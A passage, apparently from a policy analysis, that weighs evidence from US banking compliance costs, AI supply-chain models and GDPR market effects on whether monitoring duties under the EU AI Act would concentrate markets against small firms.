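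The reform is not yet law. Health ministers discussed the progress report on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, reported that Ireland, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, would seek a common position among the governments. On 3 December, the European Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and would then have to agree on a final text with the governments.

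One part of the proposal would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The company with the X-ray software would then monitor its product and report incidents mainly under device law, instead of combining two sets of rules. On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks, so they too have a stake in the outcome.

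## Banks: compliance costs and consolidation

Monitoring costs are easier to see in banking than in medical devices, where the high cost of approval makes it hard to isolate the cost of surveillance. A bank also needs approval before it opens, but for as long as it stays in business it has to watch its customers' transactions, report suspicious ones and undergo regular examinations. Economists have decades of data on banks that opened, closed or merged, so they can test whether higher costs lead to fewer firms.

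The United States had more than 14,000 banks in 1985 and about 4,400 in 2020. Over the same period, the number of banks that together held half of all bank assets fell from 91 to 10. This consolidation began long before the reforms that critics blame for it.

### Monitoring under money-laundering law

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires banks to verify their customers' identities and monitor their accounts. A bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, and a simpler report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. It must also train its staff and arrange independent tests of its controls. Federal agencies generally examine each bank's compliance program every 12 to 18 months.

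New banks get the most scrutiny, as Jones, Myers and Wilkinson explain in *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Examiners visit within six months of a bank's opening and carry out a full examination within a year. They then return every year until the bank has had three full examinations and is at least three years old.

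*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the most detailed breakdown of the costs. GAO collected data from 11 banks and credit unions (lenders owned by their members), with assets from under $50 million to over $100 billion. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but it shows what drives the cost of each task. In the table, F and v are the fixed and variable costs from the earlier formula.

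| Task | Cost in 2018 | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new customers | $5–44 per new account | v |
| Finding and reporting suspicious activity | About $300–18,000 per report filed | v, with some F |
| Reporting large cash transactions | $3–12 per report | v |
| Training | $19–350 per employee | v, as staff numbers grow with business |
| Updating written controls | About $1,800 on average at smaller banks; about $200,000 and $500,000 at the two largest | F, but higher at large banks |
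| Independent testing | About $14,000 on average for an outside auditor; about $400,000 and $600,000 in-house at the two largest | F, but higher at large banks |
| Searching records for suspects named by the authorities | 28 lists a year, usually an hour or less each with software | F |
| Software | About $1,000 to $3.4 million | F, with some v |

Total compliance costs at the 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. On average, checking customers and filing reports made up 57 percent of a bank's cost, and both tasks grow with the amount of business. If all 11 met the same standard, the fixed cost of compliance is at most about $14,000, because one credit union ran its whole program for that amount.

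Complying with the Act still took a larger share of operating expenses at small banks, about 2 percent at the three smallest compared with 0.6 percent at the three largest. One reason is that a bank has to look for suspicious activity even if it finds very little. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and reported nine. Completing and filing the reports accounted for only about 7 percent of the cost of suspicious-activity reporting.

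Another reason is that large banks have enough business to justify automation. Two community banks checked 5,000 and 6,300 money transfers by hand, which accounted for 16 and 13 percent of their compliance costs. Two of the largest banks each handled more than a million transfers, mostly with software, and needed very little staff time. One small credit union searched its records by hand for each suspect, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours a year. The earlier formula uses the same v for every firm, but a large firm can buy software that lowers it.

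One new rule cost large and small banks about the same per account. From 2018, banks had to identify the people who own or control a company that opens an account. The largest bank spent $3.7 million preparing for the rule and opened more than 36,000 such accounts that year, or about $100 per account, while a small credit union spent less than $100 and opened one such account.

Banks also saved money by turning away business that would be expensive to monitor. At least six of the 11 refused accounts to money services businesses, such as check cashers, and five offered no online banking, partly to avoid the compliance work. A CV-screening company might likewise stop offering automatic rankings but keep its other recruitment software.

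### The cost of all banking rules

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) measures the cost of complying with all bank regulation, not just money-laundering law. It uses a survey of community banks, which are mostly small and local. The survey collected dollar amounts in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting, consulting and legal work. The analysis covers the 469 banks that gave complete answers and had no more than $10 billion in assets.

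In 2014, compliance made up 8.7 percent of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. Noninterest expense covers salaries, premises and other running costs, but not the interest a bank pays. Staff accounted for more than 60 percent of compliance costs at banks of every size.

The dollar amounts show that much of the cost is not fixed. The smallest banks spent $163,800 on average and the larger ones $1.8 million, 11 times as much. But the percentages imply that the larger banks' total running costs were about 33 times as high. If compliance spending consists of a fixed cost plus a constant share of running costs, the fixed cost is about $113,000 and the share is 2.7 percent. The fixed cost would then make up about 70 percent of the smallest banks' compliance spending but only 6 percent of the larger banks'. This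 is only a rough guide because it uses just two averages.

In a follow-up survey of more than 1,000 banks, the gap was narrower, about twofold rather than threefold. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, runs the survey. According to its *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance costs from 2014 to 2016 averaged nearly 10 percent of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and just over 5 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets.

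The longest series also comes from CSBS. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses ten annual surveys from 2015 to 2024, each covering between 370 and 606 banks. Siems, the chief economist of CSBS, divided the banks into quarters by assets and compared the smallest quarter with the largest. The percentages are the share of each type of expense that the banks attributed to compliance.

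| Type of expense | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter | Years with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 10 of 10, but only weakly in 2016 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 of 10 |

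The gap between small and large banks is widest for consulting, but the St. Louis Fed found that consulting and legal work were the smallest compliance expenses. The gap in staff costs matters much more because most compliance spending goes to staff. That gap narrowed a little between 2015 and 2024, as the share of staff costs attributed to compliance rose from 12.4 to 13.9 percent at the smallest banks and from 5.6 to 9.6 percent at the largest.

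Legal costs may be the exception because a bank can buy a lawyer's time by the hour, while an employee or a software subscription is harder to divide. Siems doesn't test this explanation.

The survey has several weaknesses. The banks estimate their own compliance costs, and some may exaggerate them in the hope of lighter rules. Only 9 to 12 percent of American banks answered each year, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. CSBS's chief economist also uses the results to argue for lighter rules for small banks.

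The "largest" quarter of banks in the survey included any with at least $922 million in assets in 2024, so the figures mostly compare small banks with medium-sized ones. GAO's sample suggests that the burden is also low at giant banks, but it includes only two with more than $50 billion. In the surveys, the burden falls as community banks grow, whereas in Trebbi and Zhang's economy-wide data it rises until a workplace has about 500 employees.

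GAO's 2 percent figure for anti-money-laundering duties is more relevant to AI than the 8.7 percent figure for all banking rules, because those duties most closely resemble monitoring and incident reporting under the AI Act. The two studies cover different banks and years, but together they suggest that anti-money-laundering duties account for perhaps a quarter of a very small bank's compliance costs.

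### Efficiency or weaker compliance

Large banks could have lower relative compliance costs because they do the same work more efficiently or because they do it less well. The St. Louis Fed checked this using supervisors' confidential ratings of how well bank managers control risks and comply with the law. Ratings did not get worse as banks got larger, and the share of banks with the highest rating tended to rise. Small banks therefore seem to have paid relatively more for results that were no better.

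This supports the efficiency explanation, at least for banks with up to $10 billion in assets. But the rating covers management as a whole, and a well-run bank could still be weak at detecting money laundering. Supervisors may also give some credit for long manuals and large compliance departments, which large banks are more likely to have.

GAO didn't assess the quality of the 11 compliance programs, although it chose banks without recent formal enforcement actions over money laundering. It also left fines out of the costs, so a bank that spent too little on monitoring and later paid a large fine would look efficient in such data. US authorities imposed about $5.2 billion in penalties for money-laundering violations between 2009 and 2015.

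### Why so few new banks open

Small banks have higher relative compliance costs, but that doesn't prove the costs cause them to disappear. In Siems's data, the smallest banks earned a lower return on assets than the largest in eight of the ten years, but the difference was clear in only four. The smallest banks also had more overdue loans every year, which could explain their lower profits even if regulation had no effect. Siems writes that the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

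Critics often point to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of July 2010. *New study finds that Dodd-Frank has promoted industry consolidation and killed community banks* (2015), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites research by Marshall Lux and Robert Greene, who found that community banks lost market share twice as fast after the law as before it. But the law came soon after a financial crisis, when interest rates were near zero and the economy was weak. Comparing the years before and after the law can't separate its effect from the effects of these conditions.

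More than 130 new banks opened in an average year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in the whole period from 2010 to 2015. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the effect of regulation on bank openings from the effect of economic conditions. They modeled where and when new banks open based on interest rates, population, income and the regulations in force, using nearly 118,000 observations of American counties from 1976 to 2013.

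They then used the model to predict how many banks would open in a year under different conditions:

| Economic conditions | Post-2010 change included? | Predicted new banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No | 143 |
| 2013 | No | 35 |
| 2006 | Yes | 7 |

In one model, economic conditions in 2013 would have reduced the number of new banks by about 75 percent even if no rules had changed after the crisis. The reduction is between 61 and 86 percent in most versions of the model.

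Regulation's share of the decline isn't necessarily the other 25 percent, because the effects of the weak economy and the 2010 change overlap. The third row shows that whatever changed in 2010 could have cut new banks by 95 percent even in a healthy economy. The weak economy would have put off 75 of every 100 founders, but the new rules might have put off most of the same people, so the two effects multiply rather than add. Adams and Gramlich could not tell how much of the 2010 change was due to regulation, since it also includes the effects of near-zero interest rates and greater fear of risk. They conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of the decline.

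Other evidence in their study suggests that regulation was not the whole story:

- Running costs as a share of assets did not rise noticeably at existing banks after 2010, as one would expect if compliance had become much more expensive.
- Existing banks also opened fewer branches in new areas. Rules that applied only to new banks can't explain that.
- A new bank has few old loans at higher rates, so its profits suffer more when interest rates fall. New banks' interest margins followed the central bank's main rate very closely (a correlation of 0.92), while those of large banks followed it only loosely (0.27).

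The model also includes the money-laundering reform of 2001, which is the change most like a new monitoring duty. Fewer banks opened afterwards than expected from the other factors, and the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of the 2010 change. But this estimate has the same weakness, because it would also include the effects of any other lasting change from 2001.

Few new banks opened even after the economy recovered, which suggests that the weak economy was not the main problem. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, report that an average of fewer than seven opened each year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 from 1960 to 2006. Over the last decade the economy grew by 2.3 percent a year, and in 2023 the central bank's main interest rate passed 5 percent. New banks also remained rare after their supervision was eased. The Federal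 Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, extended the period of extra scrutiny for new banks from three to seven years in 2009. It restored the three-year period in 2016, but only nine banks opened in 2023.

Jones and colleagues attribute most of the recent decline in new banks to technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve distant towns without a branch, which leaves fewer places where a new bank would face little competition. They compared the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with eight economic, regulatory, technological and demographic factors. Their model predicts 182 new banks a year under average conditions. A typical-sized increase (one standard deviation) in private investment in information technology lowers that prediction by 88, compared with 57 for opening capital and 34 for federal regulation.

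Under the conditions of 2023, the model predicts only 16 new banks a year. Jones and colleagues give two figures for how many more would open if both regulation and opening capital fell by a typical amount: 13 in one place and "five to six" in another. The higher figure fits their other results. They estimate that the two changes would add four and seven banks separately (25 and 44 percent), and about 80 percent, or 13 banks, together. Even with those 13, the total of 29 new banks a year would be far below the old average of 185.

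These estimates are less certain than they look. The model has only 64 yearly observations, and investment in technology grew over most of the period, so its apparent effect may reflect other long-term trends, including the gradual build-up of banking rules. The model measures regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules for the whole economy. When Jones and colleagues added the share of customers who bank online, general investment in technology no longer had a clear effect. This fits their explanation, since they blame online banking more than any other technology, but it also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure.

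### Mergers

Compliance costs could also reduce the number of banks by encouraging mergers, because one compliance department can do much of the work that two did before. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, reports that 85 percent of bankers in one survey called regulatory costs important when they considered an offer to buy their bank. That does not mean these costs were decisive, and bankers might also call other factors important, such as interest rates or retirement.

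The best causal evidence on Dodd-Frank comes from stock prices. *U.S. bank M&As in the post-Dodd-Frank Act era* (Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis, 2019) covers 640 mergers announced between 1990 and 2014. It measures how much the banks' share prices rose or fell around each announcement, relative to what investors would normally expect. It then compares how this reaction changed after Dodd-Frank for mergers with combined assets below $10 billion and for larger ones.

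Investors valued small mergers more highly after the law, but their response to larger mergers didn't change. The result held when Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis matched mergers with similar characteristics, and it didn't appear when they pretended the law had passed in an earlier year. They found no such change outside the United States, which makes a worldwide cause less likely. Small banks that merged after the law also improved their profits and labor costs more than similar banks that didn't merge.

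This supports the idea that compliance costs give small banks a reason to merge. But closing duplicate branches could also lower labor costs, and the study measures the value of mergers, not how many the law caused. Small mergers became more frequent after 2010, though that could partly reflect the recovery from the crisis. Medium-sized banks may have had a different motive. According to Treasury News Network, another study found that banks affected by Dodd-Frank's size thresholds became more likely to buy other banks.

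Mergers between small banks can have little effect on national concentration but a large effect on local concentration. When two firms with market shares of a and b percent merge, the HHI rises by 2ab points. If two banks each have 0.1 percent of the national market, their merger adds only 0.02 points to the national HHI. If each has 20 percent of the market in a rural county, the same merger adds 800 points there. Local concentration matters because many customers still choose a bank near home, and the average county in Adams and Gramlich's data had an HHI of about 3,300, well within the highly concentrated range. Compliance costs could therefore reduce local competition even if they hardly affect the national market.

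### What carries over to AI

The cost pattern probably applies to AI providers too, since they also have to watch for rare problems and sort false alarms from real incidents. The gap between small and large banks in GAO's sample was about 1.4 percentage points. A gap that size could hurt a firm with thin profits but would rarely close a healthy one on its own.

The gap in compliance costs between small and large organizations could be wider at first for AI providers than for banks. Banks have had decades to develop routines for following money-laundering rules and can buy standard software. One community bank in GAO's sample paid about $7,200 a year for a program that flags unusual transactions. CV-screening companies don't yet have an equally settled standard for what to flag. But a software company may find it easier than a rural credit union to automate its own monitoring.

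How often rules change also matters. The FDIC counted 157 changes affecting community banks between 2008 and 2019, or one every 28 days. Someone at each bank has to read even a minor change and decide whether it applies. If AI law changes as often, a small provider could spend more on following the rules than on monitoring its product.

The fall in the number of new banks is much weaker evidence about AI. A bank's founder needs a charter (a licence to operate as a bank), deposit insurance and enough capital to absorb losses. Adams and Gramlich list minimum opening capital of $3 million in Georgia and $6 million in New Jersey, and New York may expect more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. A CV-screening start-up needs none of these, and its profits don't depend on the gap between the interest it earns and the interest it pays. Higher interest rates helped new banks but would make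 it harder for most start-ups to raise money.

Technology's effect on banking may be a closer parallel to AI. If online banking kept out more new banks than regulation did, the cost of training models or the reach of large software platforms could likewise keep out more AI start-ups than regulation does. A researcher who blamed the AI Act for the disappearance of AI start-ups after December 2027 could be making the same mistake as someone who blamed Dodd-Frank for the whole decline in new banks.

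Small AI companies could also leave the market as many small banks have, by selling to a competitor, which would take over their customers. If two 20-person CV-screening companies merged to share a compliance officer, large organizations would not benefit directly, and the merged company might compete with them more effectively. If a multinational bought both, the market would become more concentrated, even if both products stayed on sale.

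## Reliance on large suppliers, and the evidence from privacy law

A small firm can use AI without doing most of the monitoring itself if it buys a *hosted* system, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier records what the system does, tests it, drafts any incident reports and recovers the cost through its price. So the premise that small firms can't pass the duty on is doubtful for employers, clinics and shops that only use AI. But if they all turn to the same few suppliers, concentration rises among suppliers.

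### One thousand deployers and three suppliers

Suppose 1,000 small employers use CV-screening software from 20 suppliers, each serving 50 employers. A new duty costs each supplier €300,000 a year, or €6,000 per customer. If 17 suppliers leave and the other three divide the customers equally, the cost falls to €900 per customer.

| | With 20 suppliers | With three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that use AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
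| HHI among employers | 10 | 10 |
| HHI among suppliers | 500 | 3,333 |
| Monitoring cost per employer | €6,000 | €900 |

A researcher who counted only deployers would find that the duty had no effect, even though the supplier market was highly concentrated. In practice, fewer suppliers would probably leave, because those that remain could raise their prices.

Concentration among suppliers has mixed effects on safety. A fault at one of the three suppliers would affect a third of all employers at once. But that supplier would also see data from 333 employers, so it could notice a rare problem much sooner than a supplier serving 50.

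### Who holds which information

Monitoring requires information that no single company has. Benjamin Laufer, who studies AI supply chains, gives a medical example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A company that makes software to summarize doctors' notes can test it in clinics and track its errors, but can't easily find weaknesses the software inherits from the general-purpose model it is built on. The model's developer can test for general weaknesses but can't anticipate every clinical use.

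CV screening would divide up in a similar way:

| | What it can see | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, general test results, changes to the model | Whether a hiring decision was fair |
| Provider of the CV-screening tool | Scores at all its customers, its own adaptations, complaints it receives | Flaws inside the model; who was hired, unless employers share that |
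| Employer | Applicants, recruiters' decisions, complaints from rejected candidates | Scores at other employers, changes to the model |

Hosting reinforces this division. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer keeps its model private, adapts it with data the customer uploads, and then runs the adapted model for a fee based on use.

### What a contract can transfer

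An employer can sign a contract that pays its supplier to store logs, run bias tests, train recruiters and draft incident reports. The supplier can agree to cover some of the employer's losses if the tool is faulty. The supplier can also require employers to send it complaints and hiring outcomes, which it needs for its own monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act.

But a private contract doesn't change which company owes a duty to the authorities. The employer keeps its oversight duties under Article 26, and some of that work has to be done on site, because a supplier may never learn that a recruiter has begun to accept every ranking without opening the CVs. The employer therefore bears a modest cost whichever supplier it chooses.

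Small providers can pass less of the duty to their suppliers than small deployers can. A 20-person company that builds a CV-screening tool on a hosted model can get logs and general safety tests from the model's developer. But the developer has little reason to check whether the tool ranks older nurses unfairly, and the company must still monitor its own product and report incidents. The premise that small organizations can't pass the duty on is therefore stronger for providers than for deployers.

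### Running a model without a host

A developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's weights, so that others can download it and run it themselves. An employer that does this keeps applicants' data in-house and pays no usage fees to a model developer. It also has to build what a hosted service would often include:

- a log of inputs, outputs and model versions, which the employer now has to store itself
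- tests for drift and bias, which it repeats after every update
- alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version
- a routine for finding and fixing security flaws

An employer that runs an open-weight model itself also learns less from other users' incidents. A host that finds a fault at one customer can fix it for all of them, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it. An employer that adapts a general-purpose model to rank applicants also takes on a provider's legal duties.

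Self-hosting makes some monitoring easier, because the firm can examine the weights and the model changes only when the firm changes it. An outside host can update a model that its customers depend on. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research concluding that access through a vendor's interface is not enough for a rigorous audit. That research also calls for access to training data and evaluation logs, which downloading the weights doesn't provide.

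If monitoring costs a self-hosting employer €40,000 a year and a hosted customer €900, a new duty to monitor gives the employer a strong reason to switch to a hosted service. AI use would then shift towards large hosts even if every deployer stayed in the market. A firm can limit its dependence by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company, because it can move the same model to another host if the service gets worse.

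### Where to place the duty

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how putting the duty on the company closest to the user can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule. Lawmakers might want to put the duty there because that company knows most about how people use the system. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

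In this economic model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for one market. The developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and a company that adds an amount x of safety pays x². If the two companies split the revenue equally, each earns an extra 0.5 for each unit of safety added. Without regulation, each company adds safety until its marginal cost, 2x, equals 0.5. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

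Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must reach this level to sell anything, so it can save money by adding no safety at all. The specialist then has to do all the work:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
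| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Safety falls only slightly, but the specialist loses 97 percent of its profit while the developer earns about 30 percent more. If the specialist had even a small fixed cost, it would leave the market. Regulation can harm small firms in this way even when compliance has no large economies of scale, because the stronger company leaves its share of the work to the weaker one. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) quotes Laufer as calling this "free-riding behavior".

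In this model, a safety floor above the unregulated level can't reduce safety, but it doesn't protect the specialist. If a floor of 0.6 applies to the specialist alone, the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist's profit drops to zero. Floors for both companies work better because each can invest knowing that the other must too. Without a rule, both would gain from agreeing to invest more, but the specialist would profit from breaking the agreement once the developer had invested.

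Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak floor backfires. They find the same effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety. But the model has only one general-purpose developer, and a specialist that could choose among several might switch to one that invested more in safety. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor strictly, which current AI monitoring is far from able to support.

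The AI Act partly resembles a rule that applies only to the specialist, because the developer of a general-purpose model has duties after release only if the model poses systemic risk. If a tool is built on one of the most capable models, both the model's developer and the tool's provider will therefore have duties after release, but if it is built on a smaller model, it may be that only the provider does. Laufer writes that the paper's model does not measure any existing law, so we can't tell from it whether this gap reduces safety in practice.

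### When customers can't easily leave

Hosted systems save small firms work, but customers that depend on a supplier may monitor it less closely. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor that decides how much to reduce harm and a deployer that then decides how much to monitor. The deployer monitors to collect evidence that would help it get compensation or switch vendors. If switching is expensive, a threat to leave isn't credible and the evidence is worth less. The deployer then monitors less, so the authorities detect fewer problems and the vendor has less reason to prevent harm.

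In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing:

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost and independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The deployer stops monitoring in the last row because the vendor has removed all the risk. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not estimates for real AI systems. The vendor meets its documentation requirement in every row, including the first, so a small employer that chose a supplier by its paperwork would see no difference between the rows.

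If three suppliers handle all the monitoring for the 1,000 employers in the earlier example, and each employer has built its hiring process around one of them, the duty could have little practical effect. Rules that make it easier for employers to move their data and settings to a competing supplier would improve monitoring and help smaller suppliers win customers.

Public authorities may also become dependent on large companies. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* covers a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that EU rules rely on these companies' infrastructure and expertise. They compared the AI Act, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Their study provides evidence about how the rules are designed, but not about market shares.

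### What happened to websites' suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers the closest evidence from software. Since 25 May 2018, it has limited how companies can use personal data. It also requires them to keep records of their data processing, assess risks and report breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Websites depend on outside vendors much as small employers depend on AI suppliers. Vendors sell a site's advertising space, count its visitors and host its videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018 and recorded which vendors each one used. The researchers connected through France, so the sites treated them as EU visitors.

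One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.5. Sites mostly kept the largest ones. Among those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of the two, 98.9 percent kept Google. The HHI, based on the number of websites each vendor served, rose in the largest categories:

| Type of vendor | HHI before | One week after | End of 2018 |
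|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Visitor measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase. Without them, the HHI fell from 46 to 43. Both companies lost customers (Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 percent of the sites), but their share grew because competitors lost even more.

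Across the whole market, the change lasted about half a year. At the end of 2018, advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before the GDPR, but hosting, visitor measurement and social media had returned to their earlier levels or slightly below. Sites were also using as many vendors as before. The law may still have been having an effect, because the number of vendors per site had been growing by about 6 percent a year and would probably have reached about 15 without the GDPR. Sites may also have become less cautious when no penalties came. According to Johnson and colleagues, regulators issued the first fines for websites' cookie practices only in December 2020.

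*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the initial 17 percent increase in concentration and concludes that small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly disadvantaged. That conclusion is too strong, because concentration returned to its old level by the end of the year.

A new duty can create business for new suppliers, even if large suppliers benefit in the first months. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed 11,819 websites in countries covered by the GDPR over nine years. Fewer than 20 suppliers of consent software were active before the law, and one of them, Iubenda, served more than 40 percent of the websites that used such software. Competitors soon reduced its lead, and Cookiebot reached 16.1 percent by the end of 2020. The figures from Johnson and colleagues seem to show nearly the opposite, that a few suppliers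 come to dominate when firms buy privacy compliance from outside, but they used a list of vendors from before the GDPR, which left out newcomers in this category.

Evidence on tracking software also suggests that privacy law does not always hurt small vendors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares EU publishers with publishers elsewhere and estimates that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by 14.8 percent relative to what would have happened without it. Publishers cut about two trackers from vendors with high market shares and almost none from vendors with low shares, and concentration did not rise. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR also covers foreign websites that target people in the EU.

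### Small websites and apps

The harm to small websites may have lasted longer than the harm to small vendors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 5,790 affected websites for up to 18 months and finds the largest losses at those with little traffic. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) finds that visits became more concentrated on popular sites, most strongly three to nine months after the law took effect, and that some of the increase remained after 18 months. These are changes in visitors' behaviour, and they don't show that compliance costs caused them, because visitors may have trusted familiar sites more.

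Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entries fell by 47.2 percent.

Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40 percent. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will become popular, so a cost that discourages half of all launches also prevents many successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the total benefit to users by 32 percent.

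The average new app also had more users after the GDPR than before, as the free-entry model predicts when fixed costs rise. But the study counts apps, not companies, and a developer can withdraw an app without leaving the market. Because the GDPR affected apps worldwide, Janßen and colleagues also had no clear comparison group. They observed the market for about 17 months after the law took effect, so the 32 percent loss is a prediction of their model.

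### Costs and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It compares EU firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American firms and used 15 percent less computing. This effect lasted longer than the changes in websites' choice of vendors.

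From these changes, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive for the average firm. Data made up only 23 percent of what firms spent on data and computing together, so the cost of the two combined rose by 3.9 percent. Because data and computing are a small part of a firm's spending, total production costs rose by only 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing.

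The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which supports the claim that they comply more cheaply. But an extra 0.62 percent would rarely put a software company out of business. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, which matter most for the objection. It also excludes multinationals, so it doesn't show how small firms compare with the very largest.

Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the total cost of GDPR compliance between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firms paid about 40 times as much, so most of their cost can't have been fixed. The smaller firms could still have paid more relative to their revenue.

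Profits are a better guide to a firm's chances of survival than production costs. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied profits and sales after the GDPR and found that small technology companies suffered more than large ones. This is evidence that the law burdened small companies more heavily, but it doesn't show how many closed.

### How much of this applies to monitoring

Defenders of AI safety duties can object that the GDPR restricts how firms make money, while a monitoring duty mostly adds work. If an app earns €3,000 a year and compliance costs €2,500, the developer still earns €500 and may keep it. If restrictions on targeted advertising also cut revenue by €1,000, the developer loses €500 and withdraws it. The drop in the number of apps after the GDPR reflects both compliance costs and lost revenue.

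In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens and 48 percent additional costs. Thirty-eight percent of developers who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue, as did almost all developers who sold data to third parties. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed businesses that had already given up, as did the surveys of device makers.

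In the website data, the HHI rose by 19.3 percent in the first week among vendors that probably used personal data, compared with 5.6 percent among the others. Restrictions on data therefore seem to explain much of the increase. They may also have affected the lower figure, because nearly every vendor handles visitors' internet addresses, which also count as personal data, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of a monitoring duty.

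The GDPR results could understate the effect of AI rules on concentration in one respect. In 2018, websites could drop a vendor in minutes and faced almost no enforcement. A CV-screening provider that has to monitor its product can't comply just by removing something. It may have to collect more data, which is easier for a company with many customers.

Customers' caution could apply most directly to AI. Sites with few EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors, perhaps because the maximum fine depended on global revenue and their European business wasn't worth the risk. Concentration also rose by the same 25 points whether or not a site used consent software, so the sites' own choices mattered more than visitors' consent decisions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may see large vendors as a safer legal choice. Employers might think the same way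 about AI suppliers. A small supplier would then lose customers even if its monitoring was just as good and cost no more, unless it could prove its quality to buyers who had never heard of it.

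## Exemptions and size thresholds

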